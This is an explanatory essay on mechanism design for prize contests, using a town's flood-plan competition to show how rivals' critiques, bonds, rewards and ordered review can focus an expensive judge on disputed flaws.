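# Using competitors' critiques to direct an expensive judge to disputed flaws

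## The problem of many entries and one expensive judge

Competitors' critiques can help pick the best of many candidates when the only trustworthy judge has time for very few of them. Competitors read one another's work and earn a reward for exposing real flaws in it. The judge rules only on the claims that the critic and author still dispute. This method belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which self-interested people produce a result someone else wants. It is closely related to prediction markets and to research on debate between AI systems.

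Suppose a town offers $100,000 for the best plan to keep its low-lying district dry, and 40 engineering firms each submit a plan, or *entry*. The town trusts one hydraulic engineer, the *judge*, to tell a good plan from a bad one. In other contests, an entry might be a program, a proof or a design, and the judge might be a panel or a laboratory test, as long as the sponsor treats its verdict as the standard. The engineer charges $2,000 a day and needs three days to assess a plan properly, and the town can pay her for six days.

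Academic conferences have the same problem. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Its program committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, because AI tools now let people produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The public list for 2027 has 1,665. The committee has 99 members, so each would have about 17 papers to read even if every paper had only one reader. STOC responded by limiting authors to five submissions each and posting every submission publicly. The committee wanted authors to send finished work, and wanted reviewers to be able to use language models without breaching confidentiality. Public posting also happens to make each paper available to the people best able to find its flaws.

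### What the simple options cost

The town has three obvious options. For the third, we assume that two junior readers each spend an hour on every plan, at $50 an hour.

| Option | Judge's time | Cost on top of the prize | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge all 40 plans | 120 days | $240,000 | Few mistakes, but a bill far beyond the budget |
| Judge two plans at random | 6 days | $12,000 | A 95% chance that the judge never reads the best plan |
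| Junior readers score all 40, judge takes the top two | 6 days | $16,000 | High scores that owe much to luck or to hidden flaws |

Random sampling is worse than it may look, because even if the judge ranks her two randomly chosen plans perfectly, the better one will on average be about 14th best of the 40.

Quick screening at least covers every entry, but it tends to overestimate the entry it ranks first. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes an executive who has three months and $50,000 to estimate the value of several alternatives and then picks the one with the highest estimate. Every estimate contains some error, and picking the highest favours alternatives whose errors raised their estimates. The effect is large with 40 entries. If the real differences between plans and the readers' errors both follow bell curves of the same width, about half of the top plan's lead over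 the average is error.

More readers would average out that kind of noise, but not a mistake that all of them make. A plan that overrates its pumps includes fewer of them, so it looks cheaper and neater than an accurate plan, and a reader who cannot spot the problem will give it a higher score.

Screening without an expensive judge works when the standard is simple enough. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, filtered 14,073 machine-generated forecasting questions down to 1,499, and estimated that about 96% of its questions were unambiguous and had verifiable answers. You can tell whether a question is ambiguous by reading it, but you usually can't tell that way whether a flood plan will work.

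### Hanson's pick-a-best market

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to make a good choice with a single expensive judgement, in a post that the 2017 *Sitemap* of his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, lists as "Markets That Explain, Via Markets To Pick A Best". Hanson was answering the complaint that prediction markets, in which people trade assets that pay out if some event happens, give estimates without explaining them. He suggested a contest for the best explanation, and designed it to work for anything that people can submit and a judge can compare.

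The sponsor needs a prize, Z, and a judge who costs J and tends to prefer the better of two items. The sponsor also needs a fairly reliable test, costing B, of whether one item is overly derivative of another. Everyone who submits an item posts a *bond*, money they forfeit if a ruling goes against them, which Hanson also sets at B. Finally, some people must be able to guess how the judge will rate items.

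1. Anyone may submit a candidate with a bond, and the sponsor publishes each candidate as it arrives.
2. For each candidate c, traders buy and sell an asset that pays $1 if c wins. Its price, p_c, serves as an estimate of c's chance. One more asset, at price p_Y, covers the possibility that the winner has yet to arrive, so that p_Y plus all the p_c comes to 1.
3. Submissions close. The sponsor can now act on the candidate with the highest price.
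4. At a random moment in a final window, such as the last day, the sponsor reads off the prices and draws two candidates, with replacement, giving each a chance equal to its price.
5. The judge compares the two and names a tentative winner.
6. For a limited time, anyone who submitted earlier may claim that the tentative winner is overly derivative of their own candidate. If the test goes against the challenger, the challenger loses the bond. If it goes the other way, the tentative winner loses the bond and the challenger takes over the position.
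7. Whoever holds the position at the end collects Z, and the bets pay out.

Oddly, the sponsor can choose before the judge has looked at anything. The judge's comparison is needed mainly to settle the bets, because without it nobody would have a reason to price the candidates carefully.

A little algebra shows why the prices should move the right way. Take a plan that would beat any other in front of the judge, and let its asset trade at p. It wins if either draw picks it, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². At a price of 10 cents the asset is therefore worth 19 cents, and anyone who recognises the plan's quality can profit by buying until the price has risen. A plan that would lose every comparison wins only if both draws pick it, with probability p², so at 10 cents its asset is worth one cent and traders should sell. (This counts a double draw of the same plan as a win, a case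 Hanson does not spell out.)

The judge compares entries drawn at random, rather than the two favourites, for a reason Hanson gives in *Try Two Contest Board*, a simpler scheme in which restaurant staff move pins on a board to choose the night's two specials. The two items with the most pins may be the ones each person believes the others think best, rather than the ones anybody thinks best. Random draws give people a reason to back other items as well.

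For the town, the total would be Z + J, or $112,000 if the one comparison takes all six of the judge's days. Judging every plan would bring the total to $340,000. These totals leave out the traders' time and any subsidy needed to attract them to the market. Hanson also requires that the chance of a mistaken finding in a copying challenge stay below B/Z, because a challenger who knows that the winner copied nobody still gains Z if the test errs, and otherwise loses B. With a $2,000 bond and a $100,000 prize, that limit is 2%. Hanson said he had no theorem showing that the whole scheme works, but he was fairly confident that it does.

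The method depends on finding people who can predict the judge's conclusions. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small test of this. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for spot-checking books, picked ten claims from a history of European industrialisation. Forecasters predicted what she would conclude about each claim if she researched it for about 45 minutes, without knowing which ones she would examine. She then researched eight of them, drawn at random.

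Nineteen forecasters joined through a mailing list of people interested in such experiments. Their combined predictions scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses had scored about as badly as giving it a 5% chance, and a group of paid online crowdworkers did no better.

The forecasters were expensive, though. They cost about 120% of what Van Nostrand would have cost for the same questions, and a companion post, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, puts the return on each unit spent on them at 72% of the return from simply paying her. So the trial saved the judge hours but saved the sponsor no money. The experiment wasn't clean either, because the crowdworkers put in less effort and did not know whose judgement they were predicting, and Van Nostrand read the forecasters' evidence, stripped of their opinions,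 before she reached her own conclusions. Still, it suggests that predicting an expert takes people with some interest in the subject and time to spend on it, and in a contest the other contestants have both.

### From prices to named flaws

Hanson's procedure allows challenges only for copying, so no one can object after the comparison that the winning plan would flood the quarter. A trader who knows about this flaw can sell the plan's asset, and the price will drop, but the judge can't tell from the price what the flaw is. If the draw picks that plan anyway, she has to find the flaw herself, and she may miss it.

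Hanson's *Villain Markets* (2017) is closer to the search for flaws. A sponsor has many suspicious cases and one investigator, such as a reporter who can spend a month on one politician's finances. People bet on the chance that the investigator would find wrongdoing in each case if they investigated it. If traders put a politician's chance at 2% and someone with inside knowledge puts it at 5%, that person expects to profit from a bet that costs $3 if the investigation happens and pays $100 if it finds wrongdoing. The sponsor still picks the case at random, but weights the draw heavily towards the cases with the highest prices. In one variant, people also bet on areas within each case, so the prices indicate which part of the politician's affairs to investigate. Even then, the investigator gets no account of what is wrong there.

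Letting people submit that account is an addition to Hanson's design. It can replace or supplement market prices as the guide to where the judge should look. In the town example, plan 17 states that its pumps will lift 300 litres of water a second by eight metres, over the embankment and into the swollen river. A *rival*, meaning a firm with its own plan, submits the manufacturer's data sheet, which shows that those pumps reach 300 litres a second only up to four metres. This submission is a *critique*, a statement that a named claim in an entry is false or that a named part fails, with evidence the judge can check.

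If the firm behind plan 17 concedes the point, the judge has nothing to decide. If it replies that the data sheet describes an older model, the pump capacity becomes a *contested claim* that someone has to settle. The judge's decision on that claim is a *ruling*, which is much narrower than an assessment of the whole plan. Each side might stake a bond on the outcome, though what critics should stake and earn is a separate question.

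A ruling against plan 17 does not necessarily eliminate it. If the firm can fit stronger pumps for a few thousand dollars, the plan may still be the best of the 40. If the pump house has no room for stronger pumps and the rest of the drainage depends on that flow, the error is a *decisive flaw*, meaning one that removes the entry from contention once the judge confirms it.

### Finding a flaw and confirming one

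Confirming an error that a rival has pointed out takes the judge less time than finding it herself. To find the pump error unaided, she has to work through the whole plan, because she doesn't know where the error is or whether there is one. If the plan makes 200 claims that she could check, her three days, at eight hours each, allow about seven minutes a claim. To confirm the error once a rival has pointed to it, she needs the page of the plan, the data sheet and perhaps a phone call to the manufacturer. If that takes half an hour, she can make 96 rulings in the six days that two full assessments would take, which is more than two for every plan in the contest.

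A similar problem arose recently in mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted work by one of its AI models on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Someone looking for that error without help would have had to search 722 manuscripts, while someone checking it would have had to look at one sign and trace its consequences. Checking would still require an expert, since a wrong sign can be harmless and seeing that this one was fatal means following the argument around it, but it would be far less work than the search.

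Rivals are well placed to search for flaws. The firms in the town's contest have studied the same streets and flood records, and some of them probably considered those pumps and rejected them because of the data sheet. They know which parts of the problem are hard, and so where a competitor is likely to have cut corners. They did this work for their own plans, so the town does not have to pay for it again. They also have a motive that a hired reader lacks, since their own chance of winning rises when a strong competitor drops out.

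That expertise has gaps. If all 40 firms learned the same outdated rule for estimating peak rainfall, none of them is likely to object to it, so the judge will have to notice the error herself.

Some flaws also take nearly as much work to confirm as to find. A rival might say that plan 17 will cost twice its budget, or that residents will block the embankment in court. Either claim could be true and could be enough to ruin the plan, but the judge can't check either by looking at a data sheet. To rule on the budget, she might have to price the whole project again, which would use up her three days on that one objection.

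## One round, from entry to ruling

A contest that relies on rivals' critiques needs rules for what firms submit, how rivals object and what happens when a firm disputes an objection. The procedure below combines rules from courts, regulators and bug-finding contests and applies them to the town's 40 flood plans.

1. The town publishes the prize, the deadlines, its definition of a decisive flaw, and a list of things every plan must state, such as its cost and the flow its pumps can discharge.
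2. Each firm submits a sealed plan, with numbered claims and the evidence for each, and posts a bond.
3. Junior readers score the plans, which gives a provisional ranking.
4. The town publishes the plans, either all together or one at a time from the top of the ranking.
5. For two weeks, rivals may file critiques, each with a bond.
6. A clerk sends back incomplete critiques and merges those that describe the same flaw.
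7. The entrant has a week to answer each critique. It may concede, offer a repair that the rules allow, or contest. If it doesn't answer, it has conceded.
8. The critic reads the answer and may withdraw the critique.
9. The judge rules on the claims still in dispute, and the loser of each ruling forfeits a bond.
10. The town removes every plan with a decisive flaw that the entrant conceded or the judge confirmed.
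11. The highest-ranked remaining plan wins.

The judge works only in step 9. Most of the other rules are there to give her fewer and narrower questions.

### Claims that rivals can attack

Sealing the plans until the deadline stops firms from copying one another and commits each firm to its claims before it knows what critics will attack. Corn, Rožman and Podržaj (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiable Claims*, do this with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its fingerprint changes. In their protocol, a customer who wants a part made publishes the fingerprint of a secret design and a claim about it, such as how much material it uses. Manufacturers bid based on the claim. If the chosen manufacturer challenges it, the customer has to reveal the design, and a program checks that the file matches the fingerprint and that the claim is true. A customer who reveals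 nothing before the deadline loses the contract. In their tests, a fully contested dispute cost about seven times as much as an undisputed order.

The protocol lets a manufacturer challenge a true claim just to see the design. The town's contest also exposes designs, because 39 competitors see every published plan without having to challenge anything, so firms with trade secrets may stay away. The town could show each plan to fewer rivals, but then fewer people would look for flaws in it.

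Numbered claims keep disputes small. *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)* similarly requires parties in US federal courts to number the paragraphs of their claims and, where they can, to keep each paragraph to one set of events. Someone who disputes only part of an allegation must admit the rest. "Our pumps will keep the district dry" is too broad to rule on. Plan 17 should state separately how much water its pumps move, how high they lift it and whether they fit in the pump house. If a rival disputes only the height, the judge doesn't need to consider the pump house.

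A firm could also avoid criticism by claiming very little. A plan that never mentions power cuts contains no false statement about them, even if its pumps would stop in every storm. The list in step 1 addresses this by requiring every firm to say whether its pumps run without mains electricity. But the list only covers problems the town thought of in advance, so rivals should also be able to argue that a named part of a plan will fail.

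### What a critic has to show

Besides giving evidence against a numbered claim, a critique should explain the consequence for the plan as a whole. A critic who shows that plan 17's pumps are too weak should also show that the district would flood as a result. Code4rena, a company that runs contests to find bugs in software, has a similar rule in its *Judging criteria*. A report gets full marks only if it demonstrates both the root cause of the bug and the worst harm it can do.

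Asking for too much evidence discourages people from objecting. The US communications regulator, the FCC, publishes a map of which buildings can get broadband, based on what internet providers report, and anyone can challenge an entry. Nabi, Ritter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Red is Sus* that a resident disputing service at one address needs only a general description of the problem. A state or research group that disputes many addresses has to supply specific evidence for each one, and the FCC does not consider speed tests enough to start a challenge. That makes large challenges expensive. Ten states accounted for about 90% of the public challenges in the period the paper covers.

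The rules also have to specify who loses when the judge can't tell who is right. Plan 17's firm knows which pumps it intends to buy, while its rivals can only infer this, so once a critic has given a concrete reason for doubt, the firm should have to prove facts about its own plan. The critic should have to prove that the flaw is decisive, because otherwise critics would have a reason to file every typing error.

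How the judge should rule in close cases also depends on the harm each mistake could do. If she wrongly removes the best plan, the town loses the difference between that plan and the next best, which may be small when there are 40 plans. If she lets a bad plan through, the district may flood. This favours ruling against the entrant in close cases, but doing so would encourage *spurious critiques*, objections that their authors know, or could easily know, are wrong or immaterial, because a critic would only need to create confusion to win.

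### Conceding and repairing

People settle many disputes without a ruling when they have the chance. A broadband provider has 60 days to concede a challenge or dispute it. If it disputes the challenge, both sides get another 60 days to reach an agreement. If they don't, the FCC takes up to 90 days to decide. Nabi's team lists the outcomes for 3.6 million challenged locations on the first version of the map. Providers conceded 39% of them, another 22% ended with a change to the listed service, and challengers withdrew 15%. The FCC ruled on the remaining 24% and sided with the provider in about two-thirds of those. One challenge can cover many locations, so these were not millions of separate disputes.

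Federal contracting has a similar pattern. A company that loses a bid can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In fiscal year 2025, GAO closed 1,737 cases, ruled on the merits in 380, and upheld 53 protests (GAO, 2025). Protesters still got some form of relief 52% of the time, mainly because agencies often chose to correct the problem instead of defending their decision.

I would expect fewer concessions in a prize contest.

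A firm has more to lose by conceding than a provider does, because a decisive flaw ends its chance at $100,000, while the provider loses only one building on a map. The bonds make conceding a little more attractive if a firm forfeits its bond only after losing a ruling, because it then keeps its bond by conceding a point it knows it would lose.

Step 7 treats an unanswered critique as conceded, much as federal courts treat an allegation that a party was required to answer and did not deny. A firm could exploit this by filing dozens of weak critiques and hoping that its target misses one. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a scheme that pays users when an AI agent breaks a stated promise. The scheme makes users post a bond with each claim, and the paper gives this risk as the reason.

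A firm might also send a long reply that avoids the point, which the clerk can catch without being an engineer. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) gives a similar job to a language model in disputes between AI agents about scientific hypotheses. The model labels each of the critic's demands as answered, conceded, partly met or dropped, under instructions not to consider who is right. In the town's contest, the clerk could treat a dropped demand as a concession and send only the answered demands to the judge.

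The rule on repairs is harder to get right. If the town allowed no repairs, it might lose its best plan over an error that is easy to fix. If it allowed unlimited repairs, firms could submit rough drafts and let their rivals correct them, and rivals would have little reason to help.

Whatever the town decides, it has to announce the rule before firms write their plans. The GAO report describes an Air Force purchase of satellite terminals that had to be certified when companies submitted their proposals. ATP offered a certified terminal for $300 million, and iGov offered one for $180 million that needed modification and therefore a new certificate. The Air Force chose iGov and let it seek the certificate afterwards. ATP protested that it would have offered a different, more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait, and GAO upheld the protest. By then iGov had been working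 on the order for months, and the Air Force refused to reopen the competition because of the cost and delay. The town can avoid rulings that come too late to change the award by finishing them all before it awards the prize.

The town could reasonably allow a repair only if it arrives with the firm's reply, changes only the disputed claim and what follows directly from it, and adds no more than 2% to the plan's cost. Rivals would get a few days to attack the change, and the town would rank the plan again at its new price. A firm that contests a critique and loses would not be allowed a repair, which gives it a reason to admit mistakes early.

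Even limited repairs make work for the judge, who may have to assess the new version as well. Europe's Unified Patent Court lets patent owners defend an amended patent. According to figures published on Mondaq, the court had ruled on 56 counterclaims for revocation in infringement cases by early 2026. It revoked 17 of the patents, upheld 23 as granted, and upheld 16 only in amended form.

Critics also need a chance to withdraw a critique without penalty, and step 8 gives them one. If plan 17's firm produces a newer data sheet, the rival can drop its critique and keep its bond. The federal rules similarly give someone accused of filing an improper paper 21 days to withdraw or correct it before the accuser can ask the court for a penalty. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post suggests letting entrants withdraw a submission before anyone formally challenges it.

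### Duplicates and unchallenged claims

Several rivals will often find the same flaw. One might say that plan 17's pumps are too weak, another that water will back up into the drains, and a third that the school will flood. Code4rena treats reports as duplicates if a reasonable fix for the root cause of one would also fix the others. If stronger pumps would solve all three problems, the judge should make one ruling, using the best evidence from all three critiques. Code4rena splits the award among everyone who reported the flaw. It counts one person's duplicates as a single report, so nobody can increase their share by filing repeatedly.

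Someone other than the lead judge can do the sorting. *Judging* describes how Sherlock, another company that runs bug-finding contests, handles 500 reports. Less senior judges assess them all and merge duplicates within five days. A lead judge then has three days for a first look at the controversial ones. Contestants have 24 hours to flag decisions they think are wrong, which uses points from their reputation score.

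Claims that nobody attacks stand by default. Otherwise the judge would have to check every claim, and the critiques would save her no work. UMA, a blockchain service that answers factual questions such as who won an election, works this way. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and if nobody disputes the answer during a set period, UMA treats it as correct. It settles 99.8% of requests without a vote. But that figure measures how rarely people dispute answers, and many of UMA's questions are far easier to check than a flood plan. In the town's contest, an unchallenged claim should count only as good enough to stay in the running, not as true.

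### All at once or down the ranking

The town can open all 40 plans to critique together, or it can start with the top-ranked plan and move to the next only if that one fails. Governments often buy things in the second way. In the Philippines, according to the GPPB's *Requesting Entity*, an agency ranks bids by price and checks whether the lowest bidder qualifies. It can move to the next bidder only after disqualifying the current one. In US contracts that go to the cheapest acceptable bid, losing bidders can act as critics. Fox Rothschild, in *Establishing Prejudice in a LPTA Protest* (2018), advises them to show, if they can, that the winner's offer was technically unacceptable, in which case the award should pass to the next in line.

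To compare the judge's workload under each version, suppose half of the plans have a decisive flaw. Rivals expose 80% of those flaws and wrongly attack 20% of the sound plans. Entrants contest every critique, each attacked plan needs one ruling, and the judge is always right.

Out of 100 plans, rivals would attack 40 of the 50 flawed ones and 10 of the 50 sound ones. So the judge rules on a given plan with probability 0.5 and removes it with probability 0.4. Since each plan survives with probability 0.6, the town examines an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, plans before it finds a survivor. At half a ruling per plan, that takes about 0.83 rulings. In half of all contests, nobody attacks the top plan, so the judge does nothing. The town goes past the fifth plan only about 1% of the time.

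Opening all 40 plans and ruling on every dispute would take 20 rulings. At half an hour each, that is 10 hours of the judge's time, compared with 25 minutes (0.83 rulings) for working down the ranking. The town could manage either. But if every dispute took three days, as the objection to plan 17's budget could, 20 rulings would take 60 days and 0.83 rulings would take two and a half. The order of work therefore matters most when each ruling takes a long time.

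More generally, let f be the share of plans with a decisive flaw, d the share of those flaws that rivals expose, and s the share of sound plans they wrongly attack. On average, the town examines 1/(1 − fd) plans and the judge makes (fd + (1 − f)s)/(1 − fd) rulings. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Plans examined in order | Rulings in order | Rulings if all 40 are open |
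|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 0.83 | 20 |
| 80% of plans are flawed | 2.78 | 1.89 | 27 |
| Rivals expose only 40% of flaws | 1.25 | 0.38 | 12 |
| Rivals attack every sound plan | 1.67 | 1.50 | 36 |
| Entrants concede half of the true critiques | 1.67 | 0.50 | 12 |
| The judge gets 10% of rulings wrong | 1.59 | 0.79 | 20 |
| Each attacked plan draws three different critiques, at most one of them true | 1.67 | 1.83 | 44 |

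When rivals expose fewer flaws, more bad plans go unchallenged and the judge has less to do. A light workload is therefore not evidence that the contest is going well. Even in the original example, one winner in six would have a decisive flaw that nobody exposed.

The last row assumes that the judge takes the three critiques in random order and stops once she confirms a decisive flaw. Hanson's post mentions adding markets on whether a given challenge would succeed, and she could use their prices to decide where to start. If she always took a true critique first, the average would drop from 1.83 rulings to 1.17.

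All of these figures assume that plans are independent, so that neither a flaw in one plan nor a critic's success against it changes the odds for the next. That is unlikely if the firms learned the same methods. Suppose instead that half of contests are easy, with 20% of plans flawed, and half are hard, with 80% flawed. Half of all plans are still flawed, but the town now examines 1.98 plans on average and the judge makes 1.13 rulings. In the extreme case, where either every plan in a contest is flawed or none is, the averages rise to 3 plans and 2.1 rulings. When every plan is flawed, the winner is the first one whose flaw nobody exposes.

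Hidden flaws can raise a plan's score, so plans near the top of the ranking may be flawed more often than the rest. In that case, the 80% row may be a better guide than the first row, even if only half of all the plans are flawed.

Opening every plan at once and working down the ranking choose the same winner if rivals would file the same critiques either way and the ranking stays fixed. Opening every plan takes only one round and lets the town revise its ranking in light of smaller flaws. But it would take 1,560 readings if every firm read every other plan, compared with about 65 on average for working down the ranking. Working down the ranking takes longer, at three weeks or more for each plan.

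A compromise is to open the top five plans together and have the judge rule on them in order. There is a 99% chance that at least one survives, the judge still makes about 0.83 rulings on average, and rivals do 195 readings in a single round.

### A published proposal with bonds and juries

In *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) propose a full set of rules for a related problem, checking online articles and posts. They call the paper exploratory and report no trial of the scheme.

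An author posts a bond to back the accuracy of an article. Anyone who thinks the article is wrong can submit evidence and post a bond of the same size, but only once per article. If several people object, the system queues them in random order and hears one challenge at a time. A jury with an odd number of members decides by majority. The winner, the jurors and the platform share the loser's bond. If the challenger wins, the system dismisses everyone else in the queue. If the author wins, the system moves to the next challenger. An author who is still undefeated at the deadline gets the bond back.

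The paper doesn't specify how the loser's bond is split. If both bonds are $100 and the winner receives half of the loser's, a challenger stands to gain $50 or lose $100, and should challenge only if more than two-thirds sure of winning. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026), a scheme for compensating people whom AI agents have harmed, puts the threshold near one-half when the bonds match and challenging costs little. The scheme's operators can lower the threshold by requiring a smaller bond from challengers, but this allows more malicious disputes.

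The random queue is fair, but it can waste the jury's time. If four people challenge an article and only one has a valid point, the jury will hear 2.5 challenges on average before it finds the error. Merging and sorting the critiques first, as Sherlock does, would usually be quicker.

The juries also take a lot of time. In the paper's "standard" setting, 31 jurors spend an hour each on a dispute, while the town's engineer needs half an hour to check a data sheet. The paper also underestimates how many jurors a platform would need, because it combines disputes per hour with the hours a juror works per day. The smallest platform in its table has about 100 disputes a day. With 21 jurors spending half an hour on each dispute, it would need about 1,050 hours of jury work a day. If each juror gives two hours a day, that takes about 525 people, but the paper lists 22.

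The large jury protects against conspiracy. If 10% of potential jurors are colluding, the chance that they form a majority of a 21-person jury is about one in a million. The jury's size does much less to prevent errors that honest jurors share. Twenty-one people who can't read a pump curve may all reach the same wrong answer, so the town would still want its engineer to make the ruling.

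## When exposing a real flaw pays a rival

A rival that has found the data sheet contradicting plan 17 may still not file a critique, because writing it up takes an engineer's time and the rival loses its bond if the judge wrongly rejects the critique. A less honest rival that has found nothing wrong with plan 17 may be willing to invent a flaw. The town can use the reward and the bond to encourage the first firm to file and discourage the second.

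### One rival's decision

The decision depends on seven quantities:

- R is the reward for a confirmed flaw.
- g is the *removal gain*, the rise in a rival's expected prize when a competing plan drops out.
- B is the critic's bond.
- k is the cost of finding and proving the flaw.
- k′ is the cost of inventing an objection.
- a is the chance that the judge upholds a valid critique.
- e is the chance that she upholds a spurious one.

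If the flaw is decisive, a rival with a valid critique gains R + g when the judge upholds it and loses B when she doesn't. Filing pays if

a(R + g) − (1 − a)B > k.

An invented objection does not pay if

e(R + g) − (1 − e)B < k′.

The first condition limits how large the bond can be, and the second limits how small. Together they give

[e(R + g) − k′] / (1 − e) < B < [a(R + g) − k] / (1 − a).

Suppose the reward and removal gain together are worth $100, an honest critique costs $10, and inventing one costs nothing.

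| Judge | Upholds valid critiques | Upholds spurious critiques | Bonds that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 20% | $25 to $800 |
| Middling | 75% | 35% | $54 to $260 |
| Weak | 60% | 50% | $100 to $125 |
| No better than a coin | 50% | 50% | None |

With the strong judge, the town doesn't need to set the bond precisely. At $200, an honest critique pays until a falls to 70%, and an invented one loses money until e reaches 67%. With the weak judge and a $110 bond, an error of five percentage points in either a or e is enough to ruin the scheme. If e is really 55%, inventing objections pays, and if a is really 55%, honest critics stay away.

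Raising the reward helps a weak judge only up to a point. A workable bond exists if (a − e)(R + g) is greater than (1 − e)k − (1 − a)k′. When inventing an objection is free, R + g has to exceed about $11 with the strong judge and $50 with the weak one. But however large the reward, the highest workable bond is less than 1.5 times the lowest with the weak judge, compared with a limit of 36 times with the strong one.

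The town may therefore do better to make false objections more expensive. If the rules on evidence made a plausible fake cost $20 to put together, the lowest workable bond for the weak judge would drop from $100 to $60. The town could also give her narrower questions, if that helps her tell valid critiques from false ones.

The cost k covers only the flawed plan. Rivals also spend time checking plans that turn out to be sound, and *It Takes Two* (2024) proves a result about how hard it is to pay for that checking when cheating is rare.

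### Guessing and free withdrawals

A third kind of critic doesn't know whether its objection is true. Suppose half of all plans have weak pumps, and a firm objects to the pumps in every plan without checking. If the strong and weak judges treat these guesses like researched critiques, both will uphold 55% of them. The bond then has to exceed $122 to make guessing unprofitable. That still leaves a wide range of workable bonds with the strong judge, but a range of only $3 with the weak one.

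Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Games in Public Announcement*, call this player a chance-taker. In their model, one person publishes a result and another can check it, challenge it without checking, or do nothing. If doing nothing earns nothing, the second person never challenges blindly when checking costs less than (reward × penalty) / (reward + penalty). With a $100 reward and a $25 penalty for a failed challenge, that limit is $20. A $100 penalty raises the limit to $50. Liu and Zeng add that guessing rarely works where the challenger has to prove the case, which is another reason to require evidence with each critique.

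Even a very large bond won't stop a critic from filing weak objections in the hope that the entrant misses the deadline, because the critic can withdraw without penalty if the entrant replies. If entrants miss the deadline for one critique in 50 and R + g is $100, each filing earns the critic $2 on average. A small, nonrefundable filing fee paid to the town would solve the problem.

### Why the prize alone underpays critics in a crowd

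The town can set R to zero when there are only two entries, because a rival already gains enough when its competitor drops out. With many entries, the rivals share that gain, and each one's share is too small for this to work.

If n plans have equal chances, each wins with probability 1/n. After one drops out, each of the others wins with probability 1/(n − 1). The difference is 1/(n(n − 1)), so for a prize of Z

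g = Z / (n(n − 1)).

| Entries | Chance of winning before and after | Removal gain, $10,000 prize | Removal gain, $100,000 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% → 100% | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 | 20% → 25% | $500 | $5,000 |
| 10 | 10% → 11.1% | $111 | $1,111 |
| 40 | 2.5% → 2.56% | $6 | $64 |

In the town's contest, a plan with a 2.5% chance of winning has an expected prize of $2,500. When it drops out, those expected winnings are split among the other 39 firms, about $64 each. The firm that exposed the flaw gains only enough to pay for about 15 minutes of an engineer's time, and the 38 firms that did nothing gain the same amount.

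Even $64 overstates the firm's removal gain if other firms might file the same critique. If each of the other 38 rivals has a 10% chance of filing it, there is a 98% chance that at least one will. The firm's own critique then changes the result only 2% of the time, which reduces the gain to about $1.

Economists call this sabotage, which means spending effort or resources to lower a competitor's chance of winning. In their survey *Sabotage in Contests*, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) count exposing a politician's lies as sabotage, though they recognise that it can be good for society. They describe an attack on one contestant as a public good for all the others, so contestants should attack less as their number grows. For this reason, Konrad (2000) had called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*.

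Patents provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. When a firm successfully opposes a European patent, other firms that wanted to use the invention may benefit too. *Conflict Resolution, Public Goods, and Patent Thickets* (Harhoff, von Graevenitz and Wagner, 2016) found less opposition in fields where many others benefit when a patent is revoked. Free riding would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between technical fields. In a laboratory experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler cite, the size of the contest made no difference, but each attack hurt every opponent at once, so the attacker got the whole benefit.

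The town therefore has to pay for critiques. Suppose proving a flaw takes half a day and costs $1,000, the bond is also $1,000, and the judge upholds 90% of valid critiques. With a removal gain of $64, a rival profits from filing if the reward is above about $1,160. In the earlier example, where rivals expose a decisive flaw in 40% of plans, the town would pay 16 rewards, or about $18,500, if it opened all 40 plans. If it worked down the ranking instead, it would pay two-thirds of a reward on average, or about $770.

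The town could also give rivals more reason to look for flaws by narrowing the field before inviting critiques. If it chose five finalists with equal chances, removing one would be worth $5,000 to each of the other four. But the 35 eliminated firms would gain nothing from a removal, and one of them might have the data sheet, so the town would still want to offer them a reward.

### Near-favourites have the most to gain

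Contestants rarely have equal chances. Suppose that when one plan drops out, everyone else's chance rises in the same proportion. A firm with chance p then gains Zpq/(1 − q) when a rival plan with chance q drops out. In the model in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024), a contestant's gain from harming a rival is also proportional to the contestant's own strength.

If four firms have 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% chances of winning, removing the leader is worth $30,000 to the second firm, $15,000 to the third and $5,000 to the last. Removing the last firm would be worth only about $1,600 to the second. The leader's best target is the second firm, whose removal is worth about $21,400 to the leader.

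The gains are even more uneven when the town works down a public ranking. In the earlier example, each plan survives with a probability of 60%. The second-ranked plan wins if the first fails and it survives, which happens 24% of the time. Eliminating the first plan raises that chance to 60%, a gain worth $36,000 to the second firm. The third firm gains $14,400 and the tenth about $24.

This directs rivals' attention to the plan the town is about to choose, where an undetected flaw would do the most harm. Chowdhury and Gürtler report a similar pattern in experiments with three contestants, where the player leading at the start of the final round attracted the most sabotage. However, Hsueh finds in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* that several prizes can shift attacks towards weaker contestants. That may help a company that wants to promote several good people,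 but it would be a disadvantage for a town that needs one sound plan.

The firm with the most reason to find a real flaw in the leading plan also has the most reason to invent one. Suppose the reward is $2,000 and the judge is the strong one in the first table. The bond then has to exceed $9,500 to deter the second firm from inventing objections. But if an honest critique costs $1,000 to prepare, the tenth firm will file one only if the bond is below about $8,200, so no single bond works for both firms.

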